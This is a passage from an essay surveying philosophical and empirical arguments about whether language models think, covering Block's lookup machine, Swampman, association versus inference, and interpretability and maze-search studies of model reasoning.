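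In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (PNAS, 2026), Timkey, Huang and colleagues tracked the eyes of 368 people as they read sentences like these, mixed with ordinary ones from news and novels. They took surprisal estimates from 409 versions of language models, including GPT-2, and used the ordinary sentences to work out how surprisal relates to reading. They then used that relationship to predict how people would read the misleading sentences. The table shows the extra difficulty at the word that reveals the misreading, averaged over three types of sentence.

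| Measure | Readers | Models' prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the word when the eyes then move on | 17 ms | 12 ms (GPT-2) |
| Increase in backward eye movements | 92% | 8% at most |
| Extra time before moving past the word, when the eyes go back | 313 ms | 29 ms at most |

So predictability largely explained how people read forwards but fell far short of explaining how they went back to repair a mistake. Larger models trained on more text did worse. Assuming that difficulty rises more steeply with surprisal did not close the gap either. Among words of similar surprisal, between 12 and 15 bits, readers who went back took about 1,840 milliseconds to get past the difficulty in the misleading sentences, compared with 802 in the ordinary ones. No single rule for converting surprisal into reading time can fit both figures.

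Prediction still matters to reading. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* combines several kinds of reading experiment and supports the view that each halving of a word's probability adds about the same delay. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) attributes the difficulty behind the rereading to a change in what readers believe about the sentence's structure, apart from its particular words, though that change might itself turn out to be a kind of prediction.

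The eye-tracking results count against the slogan that people are next-token predictors too, if it is meant to describe what people do when they read. They weaken Alexander's argument about levels much less, because the experiment did not test how brains learn. He mainly claimed that learning by prediction can build something that does more than predict, and a reader who goes back to repair a misreading would be an example. The results do suggest one difference in process. A reader can look again at "found" and reprocess it, whereas GPT-2 can use its calculations for earlier words when a later word arrives but cannot redo them.

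### Explaining apparent thought by its causes

Many sceptics argue that an output that would be evidence of thought in a person is not evidence of thought in a model, once we know how the model produced it. They don't claim that training strictly rules out thought. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call their argument the etiological strategy because it appeals to the causes of the output, which may lie in the training or in the calculation that produces the words.

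They distinguish arguments that thought is not needed to explain the output from arguments that rule thought out. A sceptic making the first kind of argument says that training already explains the output, so there is no need to suppose that the model also reasons. This works only if the two explanations compete and the one from training is better.

Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that mechanical and psychological explanations usually compete. A neuroscientist can explain why someone reached for an umbrella in terms of nerve cells without disproving that the person expected rain. A sceptic who denies that a model thinks because it "just multiplies matrices" has to accept a similar argument against human beliefs or explain why it works only for models. Training on next-token prediction also does not rule out reasoning, because many of the tokens to be predicted are answers to reasoning problems.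 Their example is the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". The example is not ideal, because the sentence is common on the web and a model could simply remember how it ends. But the training objective is equally compatible with remembering and with reasoning, which is enough for their argument.

Explaining a model's output by its training is simpler because it doesn't mention beliefs or reasoning, but "it learned to predict text" fits any output after the fact, whether right or wrong. In the Sally-Anne test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. If a model passes because it can work out what people believe, it should also pass quite different tests of the same ability, which researchers can check. A sceptic may predict that the model will fail if the details change, but that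 prediction comes from a separate hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns, and needs its own evidence from altered problems.

An exclusion argument goes further and rules out thought even as a possible explanation, on the grounds that the system lacks a history that thought requires. Grzankowski and colleagues classify the stochastic parrots paper's argument from training as an exclusion argument. They reply that a network might well learn to represent people's intentions because doing so helps it predict what people write or get better ratings in posttraining. They add that cognitive science is too young for anyone to say confidently which histories a mind needs.

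These replies shift the burden of proof to the sceptic, who could still show, with a well-supported theory of thought, that a certain history is necessary. Grzankowski and colleagues also accept that the strategy plausibly works for one case, a model's descriptions of pain and joy. Human text is full of such descriptions, so training on it does seem to explain why a model produces them, without supposing that it feels anything. Their own position, which they call modest inflationism, is that people may attribute beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense. In this sense, a belief is an inner state that has content and plays the right part in causing behaviour.

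They argue partly from a default rule that something that converses coherently deserves the benefit of the doubt until there is a reason to withdraw it. They quote a later remark of Harnad's that if a lifelong pen-pal turned out to be a machine, it would be arbitrary to deny it a mind for that reason alone. Two obvious places to look for a reason to withdraw the benefit of the doubt are how the machine works and what it learned from.

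### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any typed conversation test but have no intelligence. The machine stores every possible hour-long conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the person answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on.

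In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block used the machine to defend what he called psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet only one of them be intelligent. If he is right, neither a language model's conversation nor its training data can alone settle whether it thinks, because that depends on how it processes information.

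Hanoch Ben-Yami disputed this in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). He agreed that the machine isn't intelligent, but attributed this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He compared it to a suitor who recites love poetry that another man whispers to him. The suitor's brain works normally, and the problem is that someone else composed everything he says. If Block's machine is unintelligent for the same reason, the objection doesn't apply to a language model to the extent that it composes its own sentences.

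No language model could be Block's machine, because the machine's table of conversations would be too large to store. If each word in a conversation had only 20 sensible alternatives, there would be about 10¹³⁰ conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model instead calculates a probability for every possible next token at each step. Millière and Buckner cite studies showing that models memorize some passages word for word, but that they can memorize only a limited amount and also produce text found nowhere in their training data.

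But even a program that shuffled clauses from old newspapers would produce sentences nobody had written. Millière and Buckner therefore consider a more sophisticated sceptic, who accepts that models go beyond their training text but thinks they only interpolate, meaning that they handle cases close enough to the examples in that text. Extrapolation would mean succeeding where the training offers little or no support. In their earlier survey, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), they treated the comparison with Block's machine as the null hypothesis, to be held until evidence defeats it. They found that models had exceeded many predictions about what such networks could do, but that rejecting the comparison still depended on studying how models learn and what happens inside them. Researchers have since done a good deal of this by reading and altering models' internal states.

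Cappelen and Dever don't think anyone needs to wait for those results. They hold that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from the observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They take this as data, in the way that people take it as data that a neighbour understood a question. They then argue that mental states come in networks, since a being that answers questions has beliefs, and one that makes suggestions has some goal in making them. From the initial observation, they infer that ChatGPT has these other mental states too. They do not claim that ChatGPT is conscious, and they speculate that some AI systems may have contents that people cannot grasp, so even their strong defence of machine thought leaves room for a difference in kind.

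Block's machine would also seem to understand a question about France. Cappelen and Dever could reply that no such machine exists, and that an observation can be good evidence even if it might be mistaken. That is reasonable when we judge other people, since no known person works by table lookup. But with language models, the dispute is about whether seeming to understand is a reliable sign of understanding.

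In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein checked whether models meet the conditions of existing philosophical theories of belief and desire. They found strong evidence that models represent the world but left open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Treating these as separate questions seems to fit the evidence better, because a system might represent where Paris is without having any plans.

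### What a model's talk is worth as evidence

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA had feelings. He had asked it about being turned off, and it answered that this would be exactly like death and would scare it a lot. Andrews and Birch argue in *To know if we've created sentient AI* (also in York University's YFile, 2023) that this should not persuade anyone, because human writing is full of believable descriptions of fear, and a system trained on it would be expected to produce them whether or not it felt any fear.

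The gaming problem arises when a system without feelings uses human-generated data to mimic markers of sentience, the behaviours that persuade people it has feelings. The system need not intend to deceive anyone. Gaming can also be non-verbal. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robot patient that shows pain on its face so that medical students can learn how hard to press. It registers the pressure and displays a matching expression, so its wince is no evidence of pain. By contrast, pain is a good explanation of why an injured crab nurses its wound, because nobody built the crab to resemble a suffering person and it hasn't learned from human descriptions of suffering.

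Andrews and Birch write about feeling, but the same reasoning applies to phrases such as "let me think" or "now I see my mistake". Some invented figures show how much training on human text can weaken such evidence. Suppose a system writes a thoughtful letter to someone who is undecided about whether it thinks. If a thinking system would write such a letter 95 times in 100 and an unthinking one only once, the letter should raise that person's confidence that the system thinks from 50 to 99 percent. But if the unthinking system was trained on millions of thoughtful letters and would produce one 90 times in 100, confidence should rise only to about 51 percent.

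This is where the origin of the data matters most in the dispute, and the point does not depend on any theory of meaning. It also weakens the default rule that Grzankowski and colleagues propose. Schwitzgebel and Pober, in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, defend a similar default for aliens. If visitors from another planet behaved in sophisticated ways, people should assume they were conscious, because humans would have to be inexplicably lucky to be the only ones. But they hold that this assumption lapses for systems designed to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness, so a chatbot would not deserve the benefit of the doubt that an alien pen-pal would.

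Losing evidence for a claim is different from gaining evidence against it. After reading the thoughtful letter, the undecided person is still at about 51 percent. Gaming also affects some evidence more than other evidence. A description of fear only has to sound right, which a system can achieve by imitating human text. But a solution to a new mathematical problem has to be correct, and a system can't copy it from text that doesn't contain it. Models' solutions to open problems are therefore better evidence of thinking than anything they say about their own thinking, although someone who agrees with Block will still want to know how the models found the solutions.

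Andrews and Birch draw a similar lesson and want researchers to look for features of the computation itself that a system could not have picked up from human descriptions. Birch said in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI* that he did not claim to know what those features are. He and Andrews propose to identify them by comparing animals in which sentience may have evolved separately, such as crabs, octopuses and mammals. Studying only thinking is somewhat easier, because researchers can test whether a model relies on particular inner states to get an answer without first solving the problem of consciousness.

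### Swampman and the history of a thought

Origin would matter more if it were part of what makes something a thought. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends in English and appears to carry on writing his papers, and nobody notices anything wrong. Yet Davidson held that Swampman can't recognize the friends, because he has never met them, and means nothing by "house", because he never learned the word in circumstances that could give it a meaning. He could not see how Swampman had any thoughts.

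Swampman's brain works exactly as Davidson's did, so if Davidson was right that Swampman has no thoughts, the right inner process isn't enough for thinking. Many philosophers take the case as a reason to reject theories that imply this, since Swampman can apparently plan a dinner or find an error in a proof. But some defenders of these theories accept that he has no thoughts. Their position is consistent, since membership in some kinds depends on history.

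A text-only model fails Davidson's requirement because it did not learn the word "house" in the presence of houses. But it differs from Swampman because its words have a history. Grzankowski and colleagues mention the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill as it crawls across the sand. The line is not a picture of Churchill, because he had nothing to do with its shape. When a model writes about Churchill, its words depend on what people wrote about him. Whether that connection is enough for the words to refer to him depends on how words come to refer to things.

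Another family of theories, called teleosemantic, appeals to selection instead of learning in the right circumstances. On these theories, a state in a frog's brain is about flies because states of that sort helped the frog's ancestors catch flies, and natural selection kept them for that reason. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss this as one of five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. The other four mainly concern a system's present states: whether they carry information about the world, help cause its behaviour, take part in recognizable reasoning and share a structure with what they represent. But history can matter to the information condition too, since on Fred Dretske's version, what a state represents depends on the information it carried at the end of a learning period.

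Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a language model meets the selection condition because training is a selective process. Gradient descent keeps the arrangements of weights that lower the loss, somewhat as evolution keeps what helps an animal survive. So a theory that makes history essential need not count against a model. Suppose a random number generator printed the exact weights of GPT-2. A computer running those weights would give every token the same probability as the trained model does. But on a teleosemantic theory, only the trained model's states could be about anything, because only its weights came from training on web text.

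A defender of the theory still has to say what these states would be about. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether the frog's state means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", since all three were usually present when an ancestor ate. A similar question arises about a state that GPT-2 uses after "The kettle". Training kept the state because it helped predict words such as "boiled", so its function might be to track kettles or only the word "kettle". Posttraining may give such states a further function, because it rewards an answer for being correct as well as likely.

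## The case that language models at most associate and do not infer

Even if a state inside GPT-2 is about kettles, and not only about the word "kettle", the step from that state to the next could still be quite unlike human reasoning. Someone who smells burning may think of toast because the two have often gone together, which is an association. They may also work out that somebody has left the grill on because nothing else in the kitchen is hot, which is an inference, since what they already think supports the conclusion. If language models only associate, they differ from people in how they get from one thought to the next, whatever those thoughts are about.

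### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, draw the stronger conclusion that ChatGPT has no thoughts at all. They argue from two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.

The claims that thinkers are rational and that ChatGPT is not rational can both be true only if ChatGPT does not think. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with.

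The second premise depends on ChatGPT's evidence, which Stoljar and Zhang hold is always about statistical patterns among English tokens. Suppose ChatGPT concludes that water boils at 100 degrees. The fact that "100" often follows "water boils at" is evidence about how people write, not about water. Anyone who inferred the boiling point directly from that pattern would be confusing a word with the thing it stands for. Stoljar and Zhang allow that ChatGPT's conclusions might also be about tokens, in which case its inferences could be correct, but only about words.

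A historian's evidence about a medieval battle also consists of marks on parchment. She can draw conclusions about the battle because she knows that people wrote the marks to record it. Whether a model connects text with the world in this way depends on what its states represent, so the second premise will not persuade anyone who thinks that a model can represent more than tokens.

Stoljar and Zhang say the first premise is true by and large, which leaves room for the well-known biases in human judgment. They support it by arguing that if a supposed thinker never responded correctly to its evidence, it would be better to conclude that it was not a thinker.

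Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a bad inference is still an inference. A maths teacher who finds a mistaken step in a pupil's work does not conclude that the pupil inferred nothing. Since inferring is a way of thinking, a system whose inferences are mostly bad still thinks.

Stoljar and Zhang could accept all of this. "Whatever reasons badly thinks" is consistent with "whatever thinks reasons mostly well", and together the two claims imply only that nothing reasons mostly badly. The pupil also gets many other steps right. To refute the first premise, Gottlieb and colleagues need a thinker that nearly always reasons badly. They suggest that a mind could have a bad rule built into it, such as one that infers "it rained" from "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "the ground is wet". But wet ground is some evidence of rain, so this inference may count as correct on a definition that requires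 only that the premises support the conclusion.

A clearer case would be someone who always went from "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "it rained" to "the ground is dry". But this person would be hard to tell apart from someone who used "dry" to mean wet. The first premise therefore holds up better than Gottlieb and colleagues allow, and the second is easier to dispute.

### The lutefisk and the shock collar

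Gottlieb and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that a language model has mental states that represent the world, and they claim that it then probably moves between them only by association. They don't base this claim on a neural network being made of weighted connections, since such a network might still carry out inferences. They also don't commit the redescription fallacy, because they think a model that associates would be doing more than predicting tokens.

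In an example from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, somebody eats lutefisk, a dish of dried fish treated with lye, and vomits. From then on, the smell of lutefisk makes them feel sick. Even if they learn that the fish had poison on it and the lutefisk itself was not to blame, the nausea still comes back. If they had only inferred that lutefisk was bad for them, they could have dropped that conclusion when they heard about the poison.

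On this account, only extinction or counterconditioning can change an association. Extinction is repeated exposure to one of the associated things without the other. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell will stop if it hears the bell often enough without getting food. Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value to something, as when a shock collar teaches a dog that likes leaving the yard to stay inside it. Gottlieb and colleagues use this as a test. A step between two thoughts is probably associative if only extinction or counterconditioning, and not reasons, can directly change it. They then consider four ways of changing a language model.

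A model trained only on "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense, would produce "furiously" after "sleep". If its developers then pretrained it further on the whole of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", the probability of "furiously" would gradually drop until the model produced "peacefully" instead. Gottlieb and colleagues regard this as extinction, because "sleep" keeps appearing without "furiously", just as Pavlov's dog kept hearing the bell without getting food.

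Suppose a model answers people with "that's a stupid question", which it could have picked up from internet forums. Human raters give the answer a low score, and fine-tuning makes it less likely. Gottlieb and colleagues class this as counterconditioning, with the low score in the role of the shock, though they don't assume that the score feels bad to the model.

The temperature setting controls how randomly a program picks from the model's probabilities. Raising it might change the answer to "Where is Paris?" from "In France" to "France, which is in Europe". This change involves neither extinction nor a reason, but Gottlieb and colleagues set it aside because it isn't aimed at any particular step in thought. They compare it with electrodes that make a person think of food whenever that person tries to do a sum. The electrodes would disrupt inferences and associations alike, so we couldn't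 use them to learn which of the two the person normally used.

In conversation, a user can tell a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, and the model may stop calling it the capital of Texas. A user can also give it the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, then ask what goes with 4. Models can answer 9, apparently by doubling the number and adding one. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this doesn't look much like associative learning.

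### Can a conversation give a model a reason?

Gottlieb and colleagues answer that the model's weights do not change during a conversation. They argue that someone can act on a reason only if they believe it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights. A conversation therefore cannot give the model a new belief, so the remark about Baltimore cannot be the model's reason for changing its answer.

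This is the weakest step in their argument. The weights stay fixed, but the network computes new activations (lists of numbers) for each token and uses them in later calculations. The remark about Baltimore changes these activations, which in turn change the answer. People can also use a thought without storing it. Some kinds of brain damage leave a person unable to form lasting memories, yet that person may still follow a short argument and change their mind, even if they forget the exchange within an hour.

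Gottlieb and colleagues count both passing judgments and lasting beliefs as thoughts. If a passing judgment can be a person's reason for changing an answer, they need to explain why a state in a model's activations could not be the model's reason for changing its answer.

They also consider whether the user's remark might work by redirecting the model's attention. In a language model, "attention" is a calculation of how much each token matters to the others. They reply that we can judge attention rational or irrational only when an inference controls it, as when a prejudiced recruiter looks only at certain parts of a CV. So we would have to know that the model was making an inference before we could call the change in its attention rational. That is a fair point, but it leaves open whether the change is rational. If conversation may be rational influence, they can't conclude that models respond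 only to extinction and counterconditioning.

Another problem is that how someone learned a step does not settle how the step works. Children often learn long division through drills marked right or wrong, and a child who then divides 7,392 by 12 is not just associating the two numbers with 616. Children also listen to explanations, but the same problem arises for the earlier pair of adding networks, one with stored answers and the other carrying the one. If a developer trained both on wrong sums, both would start giving wrong answers, and the change in their answers would look like extinction. The test would class both networks as associative, although one had been following a general procedure.

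### What would count as an inference?

Philosophers disagree about how much an inference requires. Under Paul Boghossian's demanding **taking condition**, a person infers that the ground is wet from the fact that it rained only if they take the rain to support that conclusion and draw it for that reason. Boghossian thinks of inference as something people do, which is why others can hold them responsible for reasoning badly. To meet his condition, a model would need something like beliefs and would have to treat some of them as reasons for others. As Millière and Buckner point out, many philosophers and cognitive scientists find such accounts too intellectual because they leave out unconscious reasoning and most of what animals do.

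Jake Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require much less for what they call a **bare inferential transition**. They give this rule as an example:

F(X)
If F(X), then G(X)
Therefore G(X)

The rule applies to chairs, couches or anything else, because it depends only on the form of the thoughts. A step counts as a bare inferential transition if the thoughts have parts arranged somewhat like the parts of a sentence, if a rule built into the system takes it from one thought to the next because of that arrangement, and if nothing else intervenes. A rule is "built in" here if it would describe every relevant step when the system made no slips. A system could have the rule and still break it most of the time, so a string of wrong answers can't show by itself that the rule is missing.

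Cameron Buckner's theory of inference is the least demanding, since it treats inference as similarity-based judgment. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, which can kick them, but some lions in the Selous Game Reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness who sees a giraffe there compares it with earlier cases and judges that it is similar. Buckner counts this as an inference, though it involves no formal rule. He regards inference as a refined form of association, so a model that only associates in Gottlieb and colleagues' sense might still infer in his. Even so, Millière and Buckner say the model would need general procedures that respond to the structure of what it represents, not just memorized pairs of inputs and outputs.

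Millière and Buckner also use the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between steps that depend on particular words and rules that apply to any subject. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" is an example of the first, and the rule about F and G is an example of the second. Researchers can look for the difference by changing the logic of a familiar problem while keeping its wording, or by changing the subject while keeping the logic.

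### Familiar puzzles with a changed answer

"Which is heavier, a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers?" is a well-known trick question whose answer is "neither." Someone who has only memorized that answer will still give it when the feathers weigh two kilograms. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems could still fail on variations of this question.

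*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes "unpuzzles", which are familiar maths and logic puzzles altered to make them trivial. For example, the puzzle of the farmer, the wolf, the goat and the cabbage would become trivial if the farmer had a boat big enough for all of them. Every model in the study did significantly worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. The researchers read the answers and attributed most of the failures to memorized web data. They concluded that the models imitated their training data and did not truly reason, and they found the same problem in the newest reasoning models of the time.

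*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports an experiment that gave models larger and larger puzzles with the same rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Eight disks take at least 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves, and the models began to fail around this size. They failed at similar points even when the researchers gave them a solution procedure to carry out. But they also failed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes just 11 moves. The researchers suggested that river crossings are rarer on the web, so the models may seldom have seen them in training. If so, the models' success depended more on how familiar a puzzle was than on how difficult it was.

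Some of the river-crossing puzzles that models failed had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the boat held three people however many pairs had to cross. With a boat of that size, the puzzle can be solved for at most 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 pairs, so no model could have solved it for six. The largest crossings therefore don't count as evidence, but this doesn't explain why models struggled with the 11-move version or the Tower of Hanoi.

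All these results come from mid-2025 models. Models have since solved open problems in mathematics, so current ones may no longer fail on the same puzzles.

Even in 2025 the failures were weak evidence that models could not infer. Grzankowski and colleagues compare them with the Moses illusion. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily say "two", although most of them know that the Ark was Noah's. They match the question to a familiar one, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason. Models also miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry", but that has more to do with their input, which may be "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than separate letters. The unpuzzles do show that the models relied heavily on remembered answers, but a remembered answer can keep a model from using a procedure that it also has.

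### Errors that people and models share

People's own reasoning depends partly on the subject. If all students read and some readers write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, since the readers who write essays might not be students. People often accept the conclusion anyway, but they are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors. In experiments published in 1983 by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and others, people accepted about 90 percent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

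Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, looked for the same pattern in several models, including GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorized the answers, and gave the same problems to people. Each kind of problem had versions that agreed with common knowledge, versions that conflicted with it or were arbitrary, and versions that used nonsense words.

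The easiest task began with a supposition such as "If puddles are bigger than seas" and asked which of two statements about seas and puddles followed. People and models mostly chose correctly, even when the right answer was absurd. Both had more trouble judging whether longer arguments were valid. They were more accurate when a valid argument had a believable conclusion or an invalid one had an unbelievable conclusion. The arguments that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models.

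The hardest task used four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and a rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, one must turn over the D and the 7, but people often pick the 3. In earlier research, even academic mathematicians got fewer than half of such problems right. The task is much easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show drinks and ages. The people in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance overall, while the models generally did somewhat better. Both people and models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, though the difference was only marginally significant for two of the models.

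If sensitivity to the subject ruled out inference, people could not infer either. The shared errors are weaker evidence that models reason the way people do. The models learned from text by people with these biases, so they might have picked up the mistakes from it, and a system that only associated would also do better with familiar subjects. The results with nonsense words are stronger evidence of inference, because people and models still distinguished valid from invalid arguments to some extent when remembered associations between the words could hardly have helped them.

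### Rules inside networks

Looking inside a network gives more direct evidence of how it gets from one state to the next. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small network of the same general design as GPT-2 to follow assignments in computer programs. A shortened program might contain these lines:

k = 2
b = 7
j = k
w = j

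To find the value of w, the network has to go from w to j, from j to k and from k to 2, and ignore b. The actual programs had 17 lines and chains of up to four steps. Wu and colleagues trained the network on 450,000 programs and tested it on 49,000 others.

Early in training, the network learned only that the answer was a digit, and got about 12 percent right. It then learned the shortcut of giving the number on the first or second line, where long chains often started. That raised its accuracy to 56 percent. Much later, its accuracy rose above 99.9 percent.

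To find out what had changed, Wu and colleagues made a copy of each program with a different number at the start of the chain. They ran the network on both versions and moved selected activations from one run to the other. If the network's answer switched to the new number, those activations must have been carrying it. This let them follow the number along the chain of variables from one layer to the next. They also found separate parts of the activations that stood for numbers and for variable names. Swapping only those parts had the expected effect in 92 percent of cases for numbers and 87 percent for names.

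The procedure works for any letters and digits, so it looks much more like following a rule than like completing "Curiosity killed the". Gottlieb and colleagues mention evidence that networks of this design do not bind variables to values, but this one learned to. The procedure is also a problem for their test, which would class it as associative because only further training could change it directly.

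They might reply that part of the network infers but the model as a whole does not. They make a similar point about vision, since the visual system infers what is out there but nobody says that the person makes those inferences. But it is unclear what more the whole model would have to do to count as inferring.

Wu and colleagues' result is limited as evidence about ChatGPT. They trained their network only on these programs and tested it on no chains longer than those in training. The network also kept using the shortcut it had learned first. It still mostly relied on that shortcut when the answer was on the first line, and used the general procedure when the shortcut would fail. So a single network can both apply a rule and rely on a crude association.

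Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, found another mixture in GPT-2 Medium, a version of GPT-2 that OpenAI trained on web text alone. They gave the model unfinished arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and counted its answer as right if it gave C a higher probability than B.

The early layers favour B, which repeats the first premise. A later component lowers the probability of B after detecting that it has appeared twice, and other components carry C to the end of the text. To test this account, Kim and colleagues replaced the output of chosen components with its average value, which removes information specific to the argument. The model did worse when they replaced the outputs of the components they had identified, but did as well as before when they replaced the outputs of all the others. The mechanism also worked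 when they replaced the letters with numbers, or "all" with "each".

The mechanism was less reliable when words replaced the letters. For "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the model still needed the same components, but they were no longer enough to restore its performance. Replacing "pilots" with another term should not matter, because the conclusion follows either way. Yet changing the first term had a large effect on the model's preference for the right answer when the terms were words, though it had barely any when they were letters. Kim and colleagues infer that knowledge about the world, carried by other components, interferes with the mechanism.

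They say that the mechanism differs from how human experts apply abstract rules of logic, and the details support this. A mechanism that suppresses a repeated term might also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which does not follow. GPT-2's accuracy ranged from 84 percent to 4 percent across fifteen valid forms of argument, so its ability did not extend to valid arguments in general. Newer models did better. Qwen2.5-1.5B, also small by current standards, got every argument with letters right and 90 percent of those with false premises. Still, even in GPT-2, a mechanism that handles arbitrary letters does more than recall which words go together, though it probably falls short of the rule that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have in mind.

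### When the working does not match the answer

Many recent models write out a long series of steps before they answer. In posttraining, developers reward them for correct final answers, usually without checking the steps. The company DeepSeek highlighted a moment when its model R1 wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem, as if it had suddenly seen the solution. Such text looks like inference, and Millière and Buckner note that writing it lets models solve step-by-step problems that they could not solve in a single pass through the network. But the extra tokens might help even if the answer does not depend on their meaning.

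Pages of ordinary prose are hard to check for this, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues used mazes in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained networks from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. Most of the networks had to write a record of an A* search before giving the path. A* is a standard algorithm that keeps a list of squares to explore and always continues from the one that seems to lie on the shortest route. A program can check every line of the search record.

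Some networks trained on the right record for each maze. Others trained on records that the researchers had swapped between mazes, so that the working had nothing to do with the problem. A third group gave only the path. Each group trained on 500,000 mazes. On new mazes of the same type, the results were:

| Training material | Correct paths | Correct paths with a valid record |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | No record |
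| Paths with the right records | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Paths with swapped records | 83.3% | 0% |

Writing a record helped a great deal, even when the record was for a different maze. In a separate test, a network trained on records for the right mazes had to solve mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training. On the hardest of these, it found only 16.2 percent of the paths, and the record was valid for 51.8 percent of those.

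Rewarding correct answers did not reliably make the records more valid. On another type of maze, it raised accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of correct paths with a valid record fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. *Position* (2025), which objects to calling such text "thinking", calls this unsurprising because the reward depends only on the answer, not on the text before it.

A single illegal step makes a whole record invalid, so a score of 51.8 percent does not mean that half the steps were wrong. The networks with swapped records had learned from examples in which the record was useless. The normal networks did much better on familiar mazes. Before any training with rewards, 81 to 98 percent of their correct paths there came with a valid record. The networks had learned only about mazes, though Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results after further training an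 existing language model, Qwen3 8B.

The experiment does show that written steps can improve a model's answers without being the reasoning behind them, so a written "aha" is poor evidence that a model has inferred anything. Nonsensical steps are also poor evidence that a model has not inferred, because the networks with swapped records still found 83.3 percent of the paths and must have calculated them in ways that the records did not describe.

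## Does thinking require having perceived anything?

If a system that has never perceived anything cannot think at all, it matters much less whether a text-only model infers or associates. Chalmers calls this idea the **sense-thought thesis**: necessarily, if S thinks at time *t*, then S was able to sense at *t* or earlier. The thesis allows that someone who goes blind and deaf can still think, but it rules out thought in a being that has never had any senses.

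If thinking requires having perceived something, and language models have no senses, then they don't think. Chalmers finds some version of this reasoning behind the objections of Harnad, Bender and Koller, and Lake and Murphy, though he grants that their claims differ.

### An old claim about human beings

Aristotle wrote that the soul never thinks without an image. Aquinas held that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses. Hume held that simple ideas first come from simple impressions, such as the experience of seeing red. Plato, by contrast, thought that people contemplate the forms before they have bodies, and Descartes thought that the pure intellect works independently of the senses.

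Aristotle's saying requires images at the time of thinking, while Aquinas and Hume seem to require only past perception. An exact copy of someone who had lost all her senses would, like Swampman, have no past and so would never have sensed anything. It could not think by Aquinas's standard, but it could by Aristotle's if it was able to form mental images.

Aristotle and Aquinas also meant their claims to apply only to human beings. Chalmers points out that both believed in beings that think without senses, such as God or the angels. His slides for the same lecture, *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023), list Berkeley and Thomas Reid as making similar exceptions. A language model isn't human either, so Aquinas's saying doesn't apply to it. The case against models needs the unrestricted thesis, which covers every possible thinker.

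The answer also depends on what counts as sensing. Chalmers distinguishes three things: input from the outside world, sensory experience, and picture-like ("analog") representation. He counts any one of them as sensing, and includes the bodily senses, such as feeling where one's limbs are. This broad definition makes the claim that thinking requires sensing harder to refute, but it also means that a text-only model counts as sensing, because it receives text from outside. If sensing requires experience, it is more plausible that the model has no senses, but less plausible that every thinker must have them. The argument that the model cannot think because it has no senses is valid only if "sensing" has the same meaning throughout.

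### From the floating man to the pure thinker

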